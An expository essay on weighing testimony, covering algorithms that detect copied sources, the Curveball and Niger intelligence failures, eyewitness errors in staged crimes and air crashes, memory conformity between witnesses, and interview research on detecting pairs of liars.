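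| Scientist and employer | Simple vote | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halevy: Google (correct) | 2 | 1.3 | 1.85 |
| Halevy: University of Washington | 3 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| Carey: University of California, Irvine (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carey: AT&T | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carey: BEA | 3 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

This method finds four of the five employers but still gets Carey's wrong. A fuller version also estimates each source's accuracy, *A*, as the average probability that its values are true. It weights the source's vote by the logarithm of *nA*/(1 − *A*), the likelihood ratio of its testimony when there are *n* equally likely wrong values. The first source's estimated accuracy rises to 0.97 and the fifth's falls to 0.21. By the fourth round, the first source's single vote for Irvine outweighs the three copied votes for BEA.

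The order of the steps matters because if the algorithm began with a simple vote, the copied mistakes would win, and the sources that shared them would look accurate rather than dependent. In the illustration, the third and fourth sources would seem the most reliable of the five.

In tests on real and synthetic data, Dong and colleagues found that allowing for copying made the results significantly more accurate. The fuller version doesn't always settle on an answer, and it stops if it starts switching back and forth between answers. Both versions assume that an independent source is more likely to give the true value than any particular false one. When most people believe the same falsehood, the algorithm will accept it as true and treat those who repeat it as well informed. Editors face the same problem when every manuscript has inherited the same mistake.

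### Curveball and the sources who agreed with him

An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories on trailers and a train. His false story helped justify the invasion of Iraq. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the claim to the United Nations in February 2003. Two official inquiries, by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2004) and the Robb–Silberman commission (2005), found that the claim rested mainly on Curveball, according to the National Security Archive. After the invasion, a US-led search team found no evidence that the laboratories had existed.

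Powell said that Curveball's account "has been corroborated by other sources", as quoted in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* He cited three such sources, and a May 2003 CIA paper, *Iraqi Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Plants*, describes what each had reported.

An Iraqi civil engineer had reported at least one truck-mounted facility at an ammunition depot in Karbala. The commission found that he provided only one such report, in 2001, and withdrew it in October 2003. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which had distributed his report, never explained why he changed his story. Before the war, satellite images had not shown the facility where he said it was, but analysts assumed Iraq was hiding it.

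The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that opposed Saddam Hussein, had introduced the DIA to a defector from Iraqi intelligence who described mobile laboratories. His interviewer suspected that someone had coached him, but the DIA's report left this out and called him reliable. In May 2002 the agency issued a warning that he had invented some of his information. It did not withdraw his report or attach the warning to it, and analysts began using the report again within months. A DIA official who knew of the warning attended meetings about Powell's speech without realizing that some of the material came from this defector. His report concerned research laboratories, so even if true, it would not have confirmed that Iraq was producing weapons.

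A third informant had reported mobile systems on trailers and railway cars for making single-cell protein, a food or animal feed grown from microbes. He conceded that they could also make biological weapons, which is a much weaker claim than that they did. He too had provided only one report about mobile facilities, and the commission's published text omits most of its discussion of him.

Curveball had supplied about a hundred reports, but in their joint estimate of October 2002, the US intelligence agencies attributed the claim to multiple sources, which hid how much it depended on one man. The Senate committee concluded that the estimate overstated what the agencies knew about Iraq's biological weapons, according to findings reproduced by OnTheIssues.

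### The checks that nobody made

German intelligence would not let the CIA question Curveball but passed his information to the DIA, as the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* explains. The DIA's human intelligence service considered itself only a "conduit" and did not try to find out whether he could have known what he claimed. It left that to analysts, who could judge whether his story was technically plausible but could not investigate him.

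Translation made Curveball's reports harder to check. He spoke in English and Arabic, his interviewers wrote their reports in another European language, and DIA officers then translated those reports into English. An analyst who wanted to compare his wording with another informant's, as an editor compares manuscripts, had only his twice-translated words.

At a meeting in December 2002, a CIA officer argued that the evidence supporting Curveball showed only that he had been to the places he described, and that he could have learned some of his details from public sources. An analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated, and the analyst's view prevailed. A German intelligence officer later said that his service had "always told them it was not proven", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*.

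Satellite images also contradicted Curveball's account. He had described trailers driving in and out of a site, but the images showed a wall blocking their route. Two foreign intelligence services had pointed this out in 2001. Analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. A programme that hides its traces might do that, but the same explanation could reconcile almost any image with the existence of the laboratories. If analysts would have gone on believing in the laboratories whatever the images showed, they could not use the images to test Curveball's story.

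After the war, investigators made the missing checks. Former supervisors, friends and relatives said that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began. Travel records showed that he was abroad in 1998, when he said he had been present at an accident that killed twelve people. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

### One source several times, or several bad sources

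Some of the apparent support for Curveball came from Curveball himself. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, when one person's account comes back through different channels and looks like several. After coalition forces found a trailer in Iraq in April 2003, Curveball picked it out from photographs as a mobile weapons plant like the one he said he had managed. In its paper, the CIA cited this and the trailer's resemblance to his description as evidence that the trailer was what he said, and also cited the trailer as confirmation of his earlier reports. The search team later concluded that the trailer was almost certainly for producing hydrogen.

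A CIA memorandum also listed in Curveball's favour that US contractors had reproduced his design and that it worked. The arms control expert Milton Leitenberg investigated and concluded that the contractors had apparently made only drawings, as Aftergood (2006) reports in *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs*. They based the drawings on Curveball's descriptions, so even a working model would have shown only that such a laboratory was possible. Curveball's reports also made analysts who doubted that Iraq had large stocks of chemical weapons more confident that it did, because they believed in the biological laboratories.

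The alleged sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq is a simpler case of one source counted several times. A foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about it in 2001 and 2002, but the CIA later concluded that all of them were based on forged documents. The forgeries contained checkable mistakes, such as giving the date of a meeting as Wednesday 7 July 2000, when that day was a Friday. If two reports had repeated the same wrong weekday, that would have been good evidence that both came from the same documents.

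Nobody has shown that the three informants who seemed to confirm Curveball's story were repeating him. The CIA found no link between Curveball and the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The idea of mobile laboratories may still have had a common origin. *Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006) describes Leitenberg's suggestion that the UN weapons inspector Scott Ritter told the group's leader, Ahmed Chalabi, in 1998 that he suspected such laboratories existed. That might explain the defector's report, but there is no evidence that it explains Curveball's.

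People can also invent the same story separately. Inspectors had searched Iraq for years without finding hidden weapons, and mobile laboratories were an obvious explanation. In the copying formula, *q* was therefore fairly high, so the informants' agreement on the general idea is poor evidence that one copied another. It is more suspicious that Curveball said one of the seven laboratories was on a train and the informant who described protein production also mentioned railway cars. The search team found no evidence of either, so this looks like a shared false detail, and somebody should have asked whether that informant had heard Curveball's story.

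If four reports all repeat one person, tracing them to their source will reveal the mistake of treating them as independent. But if four people who have never met would each tell the same story whether or not it was true, their agreement is worthless as evidence. Tracing their reports would show four separate origins, which might even seem reassuring. Investigators would also have to find out whether each person was in a position to know and what he stood to gain. The CIA believed that Curveball, for example, wanted permanent asylum.

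## Why honest witnesses contradict and influence one another

Curveball lied, but honest witnesses can also give wrong accounts. They notice different parts of the same event and fill the gaps in their memory with guesses, so their accounts often contradict each other. They also talk to each other, and may then agree on something that only one of them saw, or that nobody saw.

### Staged crimes in the lecture room

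In 1901 two students in Franz von Liszt's criminology seminar in Berlin acted out a scripted quarrel in which one of them drew a revolver. Von Liszt, who was working with William Stern, one of the first psychologists to study testimony, asked the other students for accounts of the scene, some immediately and some later. Hugo Münsterberg, a German psychologist at Harvard, described the results in *On the Witness Stand* (1908). The best account had mistakes on 26 per cent of the points and the worst on 80 per cent. Some students attributed speech to people who had watched in silence.

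Those percentages count omissions as mistakes, so they exaggerate how often the students said something false. But false statements were common too. Stern showed people pictures for less than a minute, asked them to describe what they had seen, and concluded that error-free recall was the exception.

Münsterberg also describes a scientific meeting in Göttingen where a clown burst into the room, chased by a man with a revolver. Forty scholars wrote accounts of the scene, and only six made no false statements. The man with the revolver was bareheaded, but only four people noticed, and the others described him wearing various kinds of hat. A majority vote would therefore have been wrong, but an investigator who compared the accounts closely would have seen that the witnesses disagreed about the kind of hat, which suggests that they were guessing.

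The evidence scholar Wigmore answered the psychologist Münsterberg in 1909 with a satire in which Münsterberg is tried for libelling the legal profession. Wigmore's serious complaint was that psychologists had no tested method for courts to use. Experiments with staged crimes had shown that honest people make many mistakes, but not how to tell which of their statements are wrong.

### Does a contradiction discredit the rest?

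Courts and police often rely on consistency to find errors and lies. People most often cite inconsistency as their reason for disbelieving someone, according to *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception* (Fisher, Vrij and Leins, 2013). According to In-Mind's *Seeing and Believing*, police officers distrust accounts that change between tellings, and American judges tell jurors to consider consistency.

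*The Relation between Consistency and Accuracy of Eyewitness Testimony* (Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell, 2009) compares what courts assume about witnesses who contradict themselves with the results of experiments. Courts assume, first, that a detail is doubtful if the witness has contradicted herself about it. This is true: if Marta first says that the waiter's shirt was blue and later that it was green, at most one answer is right, so contradictory answers can't be right more than half the time on average. Courts also assume that a witness who contradicts herself about the shirt is probably wrong about everything else, but the experiments give this little support.

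Brewer, Potter and colleagues (1999), in *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy*, twice interviewed witnesses to a simulated crime. The number of contradictions between each witness's two interviews helped predict how accurate the witness was overall. But neither consistency nor accuracy on one aspect of the testimony predicted accuracy on the other aspects.

A contradiction can be strong evidence about one detail and weak evidence about the rest, as a simple model shows. Suppose that half of all witnesses remember any given detail with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.7. Witnesses who don't remember a detail guess among five possible answers, and make a new guess in the second interview. An answer that the witness later contradicts is then always a guess and is right only 20% of the time, while an answer that the witness repeats is right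 96% of the time.

A good witness will contradict herself on 8 per cent of details and a poor one on 24 per cent. If the two kinds are equally common, the odds after one contradiction are 3 to 1 that she is a poor witness. But even poor witnesses get 76 per cent of details right, and good ones get 92 per cent right, so the contradiction lowers the expected accuracy of her other answers only from 84 to 80 per cent. A contradiction would matter much more if she were lying, because a liar may have invented the whole story.

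Omissions and newly remembered details are weaker signs of error than contradictions. In an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher (2006), witnesses recalled a filmed robbery twice, and nearly all of them remembered something new the second time. About 87 per cent of these new details were correct. Witnesses may recall new details simply because the second interviewer asks different questions. CREST's guide for interviewers, *When does inconsistency matter*, advises identifying the type of inconsistency before judging accuracy, since only some types are linked to errors of memory.

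### 354 witnesses to one crash

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines flight 587 crashed in a residential part of New York shortly after take-off, killing 265 people. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a first summary of the eyewitness accounts in June 2002, and its *Witness Group Factual Report* (2002) gave fuller figures in August.

| What witnesses reported | June (349 accounts) | August (354 witnesses) |
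|---|---|---|
| Fire in the air | 52% | 56% |
| No fire | 20% | 22% |
| Smoke | 22% | 23% |
| No smoke | 20% | 21% |
| A left turn | 18% | 19% |
| A right turn | 18% | 8% |
| Something falling off | 57% | 64% |
| Nothing falling off | 9% | 11% |

Witnesses in the June count split evenly over whether the aeroplane turned left or right, but that even split disappeared in the fuller count. Many of the other differences may not be contradictions, because the NTSB counted what each witness saw at any point, and some watched only the last few seconds. If the aeroplane caught fire in mid-air, a witness who saw flames and another who looked away before the fire and saw none could both be right.

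Investigators used the flight recorders and wreckage to settle most of the questions. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) concludes that the first officer pushed the rudder pedals back and forth in the turbulence behind another aircraft until the load broke off the tail fin. One recorder registered a sideways jolt just as another picked up a loud bang. The fin lay about a mile from the main wreckage. Both engines also came off before the crash, so the witnesses who reported seeing things fall were right.

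The reports of fire were probably right too, but misleading about the cause. Investigators thought that people had seen fuel igniting as the engines tore away, or flames from engines whose airflow had been disrupted. Either would have happened after the fin had come off. An investigator who believed the majority's reports of fire and assumed that the fire caused the crash would have got the order of events wrong. Only 39 witnesses made the decisive observation that something fell from the tail.

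Two of those 39 stood about five blocks apart. One heard a pop, saw the left engine on fire and saw what he took to be the top of the tail falling. The other saw the fin come off, then the rudder separate from it, and saw no fire before the crash. Despite differing about the fire, both reported that part of the tail came off. If the investigators had dismissed either man over the fire, they would have lost good evidence about the fin.

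How investigators collected the accounts may also have affected the figures. In an update published before the June summary, the NTSB said that most of the people identified so far had not mentioned fire or smoke. Its questionnaire asked about both, and by August 56 per cent of witnesses had reported fire. The question may have helped people remember a fire they had seen, or it may have led them to report one they hadn't. The August count also left out people who had said only that they saw a plane crash, which would raise the percentage even if nobody changed their account.

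Tallies like this can also hide contradictions. If a witness saw the left engine fall according to the FBI's notes but the right engine according to the police notes, the NTSB normally recorded an unspecified engine. If the witness saw something fall according to one set of notes but nothing fall according to the other, the NTSB recorded neither claim.

### Streaks of light over Long Island

TWA flight 800 exploded off Long Island on 17 July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Witness Group Study Report* (2000), 258 of 736 witnesses described a streak of light, and many people took it for a missile. The wreckage indicated instead that fuel vapour had exploded in the centre tank. The NTSB's *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* (2000) concluded that the nose then broke off and the rest of the aeroplane flew on, burning and at first climbing, until it became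 a fireball about 34 seconds after the explosion.

A missile and a burning aeroplane would both have led many people to report a streak of light, so the 258 reports are good evidence of a light in the sky but hardly help to decide what it was. Timing was more useful, because a missile that caused the explosion must have been launched at least 41 seconds before the fireball developed. A helicopter pilot reported seeing the streak only one to five seconds before the fireball, so he was probably watching the last stage of the break-up.

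A passenger on another airliner saw a small aircraft pass below him and then, 15 to 20 seconds later, a flare. Radar tracks showed that the small aircraft passed at about the time of the explosion, so the flare appeared too late to have been a missile that caused it.

Investigators also worked out what witnesses to a missile strike should have seen. A light would have risen steeply for about eight seconds and gone out. A second, slower light would have appeared up to seven seconds later and moved across the sky for about half a minute before turning into a fireball. No witness described that sequence. The FBI's interview notes were often incomplete, but the agents were looking for signs of a missile and would probably have recorded such an account. CIA analysts, who studied the statements for eight months, also concluded that the witnesses had not seen a missile.

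Some accounts remained hard to explain. Fifty-six witnesses said the streak rose almost vertically or came from the surface or the horizon, which did not fit the aeroplane's path. They were more than a fifth of the people who reported a streak, although the NTSB called this a small percentage of the observations. Some may have been watching the aeroplane fly towards them, which can look like climbing. Others saw the light beyond a house or an island and may have thought it started there. Three witnesses who had seemed to describe a launch from the surface said in later interviews that they had first noticed the light in the air.

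These explanations are plausible, but the NTSB could not test most of them on individual witnesses. The Village Voice's *Flight 800's Last Stage* objects that many of the FBI's notes describe a light rising before the fireball and that it is unclear how the CIA chose the accounts it analysed. In 2013 former investigators petitioned the NTSB to reopen the case. Some argued that as many as three missiles had hit the aeroplane, according to Flying's *NTSB Rejects TWA Flight 800 Missile Claim*. The NTSB rejected the petition the following year. The wreckage and the timing are stronger evidence than the 56 accounts, because witnesses might easily report a rising light whether or not a missile hit the aeroplane.

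The NTSB had at least two people independently read each witness's file and answer a list of questions about it. For 361 of the 755 files, the readers disagreed on at least one important question. Investigators who compare written summaries may therefore find contradictions introduced by the note-taker or the reader.

The FBI's notes also created false agreement. When agents interviewed people in small groups, they tended to write as if everyone had seen and remembered the same things, especially with married couples. One set of notes gives mainly one person's account and adds that the other corroborated it. In another joint interview, however, the agents recorded that two witnesses who had stood together put the light at about 30 miles away and at five or six. (It was about 26.)

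### When witnesses talk

Honest witnesses can agree on a mistake, sometimes with terrible results. According to In-Mind, a Maryland jury convicted Kirk Bloodsworth of the rape and murder of a child after five eyewitnesses testified against him. DNA tests cleared him in 1993. Conversation between witnesses is one of several reasons they can agree on a mistake, and psychologists have studied it by showing people different things.

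In *Memory conformity* (2003), Gabbert, Memon and Allan showed the two members of each pair different films of the same event, in which a young woman entered an empty office. The films were shot from different angles, so each showed details the other did not. Only one, for example, showed her taking money from a wallet. Some pairs then discussed the event, while others were not allowed to. Afterwards each person recalled it alone.

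Of those who had talked with their partner, 71 per cent reported at least one detail they could have learned only from that partner. About 60 per cent of those who had not seen the theft still said the woman was guilty. Gabbert and colleagues found no difference in this respect between people aged 18 to 30 and those aged 60 to 80.

The partner had seen these details, so most of what people borrowed was accurate. But an investigator who interviewed both would have thought that two people saw the theft when only one did. If that witness had been mistaken, the other's agreement would have made the mistake look corroborated.

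Suppose, as in the restaurant example, that Marta and Idris are honest and that each, answering separately, has an 89 per cent chance of naming the right table out of five. If they never talk, the chance that they both name the same wrong table is about 0.3 per cent. If Idris adopts Marta's answer half the time, this rises to nearly 6 per cent. The chance that they are right when they agree falls from 99.6 to about 94 per cent, not far above the 89 per cent for Marta alone.

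Ito and colleagues (2019) repeated the basic finding in ten countries with a different method, developed by Kazuo Mori. Two films are projected onto one screen, and people sitting together wear different polarizing glasses, so they see different versions without knowing it. After pairs had discussed some of the details on which their versions differed, they made more errors on those details than on the ones they had not discussed. The effect may be stronger between people who know each other. Hope and colleagues (2008) found that friends and couples took more from each other's accounts than strangers did. This matters because people often witness incidents with friends.

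Witnesses may repeat what someone else said because they don't want to disagree, because they think the other person is more likely to be right, or because they have come to remember it themselves. *When Eyewitnesses Talk, Justice Is Distorted*, from the Association for Psychological Science, explains that witnesses give more weight to people who seem confident or expert. In a private interview, a witness who was only being polite may give her own version, but one whose memory has changed will not know that her version was ever different.

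There is some evidence that the experiments overstate how much memory changes. Bodner, Musch and Azad (2009) found that people reported fewer of their partner's details if they had been told to include only what they had seen themselves. Some participants in other experiments may have thought they should report everything they knew. A court would want to know which details are second-hand, and witnesses can apparently sometimes identify them if asked.

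### The second man in Oklahoma City

In April 1995 Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb and killed 168 people. He had hired the truck two days earlier from a shop in Kansas, where three people saw him. One of them, a mechanic called Tom Kessinger, described a second man who had come with him. The FBI began a national search for this man, whom it called "John Doe 2".

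The other two employees did not describe a companion at first, but later said there had been one. Memon and Wright (1999) suggest in *The Psychologist* that Kessinger's confident account influenced them. The FBI eventually concluded that Kessinger had confused two visits. The day after McVeigh collected the truck, a soldier had come to the shop with another soldier, Todd Bunting, who matched the description of John Doe 2 but had nothing to do with the bombing.

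Nobody can now show that the employees changed their accounts because they had talked. They worked in the same shop and may each have confused the same two visits. In that case their shared mistake came from the second visit, and keeping the three apart would not have prevented it. Still, if investigators had taken a detailed statement from each employee before the three talked, and asked how many people had come with McVeigh, they would have known whether Kessinger was the only one who remembered a second man.

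### Taking statements early and separately

Witnesses usually talk before an investigator arrives. In a survey by Paterson and Kemp (2006), 86 per cent of people who had witnessed a serious event with others said that they had discussed it with them. The US Justice Department's *Eyewitness Evidence* (1999), a guide for police, tells officers to separate witnesses, ask them not to discuss the incident, and use open-ended questions. (English rules on officers who confer after a shooting have a similar purpose.)

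An early statement may also protect the witness's memory, though the evidence is mixed. Gabbert, Hope and colleagues (2012) found that people who completed a written interview soon after seeing an event were later more accurate and more resistant to misleading information than people who had not. But Chan, Thomas and Bulevich (2009) found that people who answered questions about a television programme before hearing an inaccurate summary of it were more likely to repeat the summary's errors than people who had not been questioned, perhaps because the questions made them pay more attention to the same points in the summary.

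Whoever is right, the main benefit of taking statements before witnesses talk to each other is that later influence cannot change the record of what each said independently. If Idris says on Thursday night that he didn't notice the waiter and says a week later that the waiter had a beard, the investigator can ask whether Marta mentioned a beard to him. Without the first statement, his account and Marta's would seem to agree.

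Open questions, such as "What did you see?", prevent the interviewer from becoming a common source for witnesses' accounts. Some of the questions the FBI suggested to its agents after the TWA crash assumed there had been a missile, such as how long it had flown. The NTSB pointed to research in which people were more likely to say yes when asked whether they had seen "the" broken headlight than when asked about "a" broken headlight. If an interviewer asks fifty people the same leading question, their answers may match even if they have never met.

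Witnesses who never meet can also share a source, such as the news. Many of the TWA witnesses did not realize that they had seen an air crash until they saw the news, and one decided that he had seen a missile after hearing news reports. *Witnesses*, a presentation by Mayer, the head of the NTSB's witness group, lists other witnesses, repeated questioning and apparently knowledgeable interviewers among the likely causes of memory errors in that case. Investigators should therefore ask each witness whom they have talked to, what they have read or watched, and which details came from those sources. They can then discount agreement on those details without discarding the rest of the account.

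### Does discussion help people remember?

Witnesses who talk to each other can recall things that really happened and correct each other's mistakes, which is an argument against keeping them apart. Discussion seems to reduce errors. Vredeveldt, Hildebrandt and van Koppen (2016) interviewed couples who had seen a play, some together and some separately. Those interviewed together made fewer mistakes than pairs interviewed apart, and they remembered more if they listened to each other and built on what the other had said.

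Groups often remember less in total than the same number of people working separately. Weldon and Bellinger (1997) found that groups of three recalled less than three people working alone, whose answers were pooled with each item counted once. One likely reason is that people lose track of their own recollections while listening to someone else's.

A joint interview may give an investigator a fuller story, but it makes it harder to tell whether the story is true. Once two witnesses have corrected each other, the investigator can no longer see where they disagreed, and the witnesses may have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

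The investigator can solve much of this problem by first taking a full statement from each witness alone, and then bringing them together to see what else they remember. Anything new from the joint interview is a useful lead, but it counts as a single account however many witnesses agree on it. If Marta and Idris remember together that a delivery van blocked the restaurant's door, the investigator should look for the driver.

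## Experiments on pairs and groups of liars, 2003 to 2026

Honest people often contradict each other, but liars who have prepared together may agree on nearly everything. Since 2003 psychologists have tested this by asking pairs of people to invent a shared alibi and comparing them with pairs who tell the truth. They have also looked for questioning methods that make agreement useful evidence again.

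### Liars who agree more than honest people

*Partners in crime* (Granhag, Stromwall and Jonsson, 2003) reported one of the first of these experiments, which compared ten pairs who told the truth about an alibi with ten pairs who had made one up. Each person was interrogated twice. The liars agreed with their partners more than the truth-tellers did. Comparing each person's two interrogations did not expose the liars either, because liars and truth-tellers were equally consistent over time, although the truth-tellers added more new details.

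The researchers call their explanation "repeat versus reconstruct". Liars memorize a story and try to repeat it, while honest people rebuild the event from memory each time, so they gain, lose and change details. Two honest people also work from different memories, whereas two liars both draw on the story they agreed beforehand.

Liars also say less. Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016), in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, reviewed 20 studies of deception by groups. Honest groups seldom prepare, because they expect the truth to be obvious, and they try to tell the interviewer everything. Lying groups prepare answers to likely questions and keep them short and vague, because any extra detail could contradict another member's account.

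Suppose, for example, that Marta and Idris could truthfully mention 40 things about their dinner, and each mentions 20 of them at random. On average, ten will appear in both accounts, so each confirms half of what the other says. Now suppose that they are lying, have agreed on 15 details, and each remember to mention 12. On average, they will share 9.6 details, or 80 per cent of what each says. They don't contradict each other in either case, but their accounts look much more consistent when they are lying.

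In a companion study, the team behind the 2003 experiment asked 120 students to judge which pairs were lying. The students most often gave consistency within the pair as their reason, but neither this nor any other reason they gave was much use for telling liars from truth-tellers. Vernham and colleagues report that the students were between 52.5 and 70 per cent accurate, depending on how they made their judgements. Seeing more of the statements did not improve their accuracy.

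In a survey of 246 people reported in *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026), 76 per cent thought that liars' statements contain more inconsistencies. Research on truthful and false statements in general gives this belief some support, but the belief can mislead an investigator who is comparing two people with a prepared story. Bogaard and colleagues also found that people who knew more about which verbal signs are valid rated true statements as slightly more credible, but were no better at recognizing lies.

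The 2003 result came from only 20 pairs and could have been due to chance, but *Partners under pressure* (2017) reports the same pattern in suspects and their alibi witnesses. Lying pairs were considerably more consistent than honest ones. Both kinds of pair agreed less about less noticeable details, but the honest pairs' agreement fell much more. Asking about obscure details may therefore make honest people look worse, so unanticipated questions need to be about things that people who were there would have noticed.

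### Drawing the restaurant

Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, tested such questions on honest pairs who had eaten lunch together in a restaurant and lying pairs who only pretended they had. All the pairs had a chance to prepare before an interviewer questioned each person alone.

The interviewer began with questions that liars would expect, such as what they had done in the restaurant. The interviewer then asked questions about space and time, such as where the closest diners had been sitting and which of the two had finished eating first. Each person also had to sketch the layout of the restaurant.

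The liars' answers to the expected questions matched about as well as those of the honest pairs, so comparing them did not reveal who was lying. But the liars' sketches and their answers about the layout, which they had not anticipated having to give, matched less well. The researchers could classify up to 80 per cent of the pairs correctly from the responses to these unanticipated questions, and the sketches worked particularly well.

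If 80 per cent of both honest and lying pairs were classified correctly, lying pairs would be four times as likely as honest pairs to produce a poor match, which is useful evidence but far from proof. The 80 per cent figure is also the best result from several measures, so accuracy would probably be lower if an investigator put the same questions to new pairs.

Drawings may work well because it is hard to draw an object without deciding where it goes. A liar can say that the restaurant had a bar without saying which wall it was on. A later article, also called *Outsmarting the Liars* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2011), describes an experiment in which 31 people played secret agents and collected a device from another agent. About half of them then lied about where they had collected it. When they drew the place, 12 of the 15 truth-tellers included the other agent, but only 2 of the 16 liars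 did. Liars were about four times as likely as truth-tellers to leave the agent out. In spoken descriptions they were only about twice as likely to do so, because many truth-tellers forgot to mention the agent too.

Other researchers have found that unanticipated questions also help distinguish honest from lying pairs of children, and honest groups from groups lying about their plans instead of their past. Vernham and colleagues give success rates from about 60 to 100 per cent across the studies of groups that classified people as liars or truth-tellers. In one experiment, a partial exception, honest groups of three were more consistent than lying ones on both the expected and the unexpected questions. This result supports the use of consistency to detect lies, but not the idea that surprise makes it useful.

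### When surprise questions fail

The results are worse when an interviewer has to judge one person on the spot. In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018) sent 60 students across a university campus to collect boxes. Another 60 read the instructions, studied a map and had five minutes to plan how to pretend they had done the task. Ten doctoral students each interviewed twelve people. They asked everyone five general questions, then five more that were general, about how the person had planned the task, or about space and time.

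The interviewers were right 54 per cent of the time overall, which is hardly better than guessing. The last column shows the percentage of liars they judged to be lying, divided by the percentage of honest people they judged to be lying.

| Last five questions | Truth-tellers judged correctly | Liars judged correctly | Overall | Likelihood ratio of a "lying" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 75% | 20% | 48% | 0.8 |
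| Planning | 60% | 40% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Space and time | 75% | 55% | 65% | 2.2 |

The 65 per cent for questions about space and time was not significantly better than chance. But it comes from only 40 interviews, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 50 to 80 per cent. This experiment alone cannot show whether such questions are useless or work as well as they did in 2009.

Parkhouse and Ormerod found that liars and honest people both considered unexpected questions more demanding than expected ones, and by about as much. The usual explanation for surprise questions is that they make liars think harder, while honest people simply consult their memories. The surprise questions were also only somewhat less expected than the others. On a scale from 1 (completely expected) to 7 (completely unexpected), people gave the supposedly predictable questions an average of 4.1 and the surprising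 ones 5.4.

The most important difference from the restaurant experiment is that these interviewers had no second account to compare. If Marta says the nearest diners were behind her, her answer may sound natural, and it becomes suspicious only when Idris says they had the room to themselves. An experiment on single interviewees can show that surprise questions don't make lies easy to recognize in one person's answers, but it can't test whether they make liars contradict each other.

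Accuracy also depends on who judges and when, because reading a transcript later is easier than judging while running an interview. In a second experiment, Parkhouse and Ormerod gave transcripts of the interviews to other people, who judged more accurately when the questions had been unexpected, especially questions about space and time. But in *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket When You Were Stung* (2010), Liu, Granhag and colleagues found that adults judging whether children were lying were right 57 per cent of the time and did no better after watching children answer unanticipated questions.

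The most widely quoted figure comes from a 2017 meta-analysis by Vrij and others, which put the accuracy of "cognitive" methods of lie detection, including unanticipated questions, at 71 per cent, against 56 per cent for ordinary interviews. According to Parkhouse and Ormerod, Levine and colleagues objected that this average mixed two kinds of result. Statistical programs that sorted people by features of their coded answers were right 78 per cent of the time, while human judges were right only 62 per cent of the time. Investigators who compare written answers point by point work more like the programs than the judges, which is a reason to write the answers down and compare them after the interviews.

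Surprise questions also work only once. Mac Giolla and Granhag asked people the same "unanticipated" questions in three interviews held close together, and found that liars repeated themselves as consistently as truth-tellers did. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip, Martínez and colleagues, 2018) points out that the questions were no longer a surprise after the first interview. The answers the liars had invented in that interview were still fresh in their minds.

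British security researchers now advise practitioners to ask unanticipated questions. CREST's *Unexpected Question Guide* includes examples for single and multiple interviewees. The evidence is stronger for using these questions to compare the accounts of people who claim to have been together than for judging whether one person sounds honest.

### A second interview without warning

If liars succeed by repeating a memorized story, an interviewer can try to stop them from memorizing it. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* describes an experiment that tried this with 48 criminology students. Half stole a wallet from a seminar room. The other half spent a few minutes on each of four harmless tasks, such as playing Tetris. Both groups then had to convince an interviewer that they had been doing the tasks.

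The thieves could ask the experimenter anything about the tasks before the interview. Of their 215 questions, 197 concerned central matters, such as what the tasks were, and five concerned peripheral details. The interviewer then asked 16 short questions, half central and half peripheral, and told everyone to answer quickly. A week later the students were asked the same questions, which few of them had expected.

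Innocent students gave the same answer in both interviews 89 per cent of the time, and guilty ones 71 per cent. The gap was larger for central details than for peripheral ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This was partly because guilty students often gave evasive answers to peripheral questions, and "I don't remember" counted as consistent if they said it twice. About 28 per cent of the guilty students' answers were evasive, compared with 6 per cent of the innocent students'.

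The researchers then tested how well a statistical program could distinguish the two groups. For the combined measure in the table, they counted a repeated evasive answer as a sign of lying.

| Basis for the decision | Innocent students identified | Guilty students identified | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency between interviews | 71% | 67% | 69% |
| Evasive answers | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Both combined | 96% | 92% | 94% |
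| Interviewers' own judgement | 71% | 40% | 54% |

Masip and colleagues later taught these signs to 475 students and 142 police officers, who read the transcripts and judged them with accuracy ranging from 60 to over 90 per cent. Readers who received no instructions were about 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they noticed the same signs themselves. This shows that people can apply the method, but it is not an independent test of it, because the researchers had identified the signs from the answers of 48 suspects and each reader judged 12 of those same suspects.

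The method may be much less reliable on real suspects. The innocent students had done something unusual under observation just before their first interview, so they had little reason to say "I don't remember". An honest person questioned by police about an ordinary evening several months ago may have to say it often. The guilty students knew their alibi only from a short conversation. The technique is promising, but it needs testing on new suspects and on alibis that liars have had more time to learn.

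### Withholding the evidence

Investigators can test a suspect's account against evidence the suspect doesn't know they have. In the strategic use of evidence (SUE), the interviewer asks an open question, then narrower ones, and reveals the evidence only after the suspect has committed to an answer. Vrij and colleagues give the example of a camera that filmed the suspect's car on a Sunday afternoon. The interviewer asks what the suspect did that afternoon, and then whether the suspect or anyone else drove the car. An innocent driver will probably mention the trip, while a guilty one tends to avoid the subject or contradict the recording by denying the trip.

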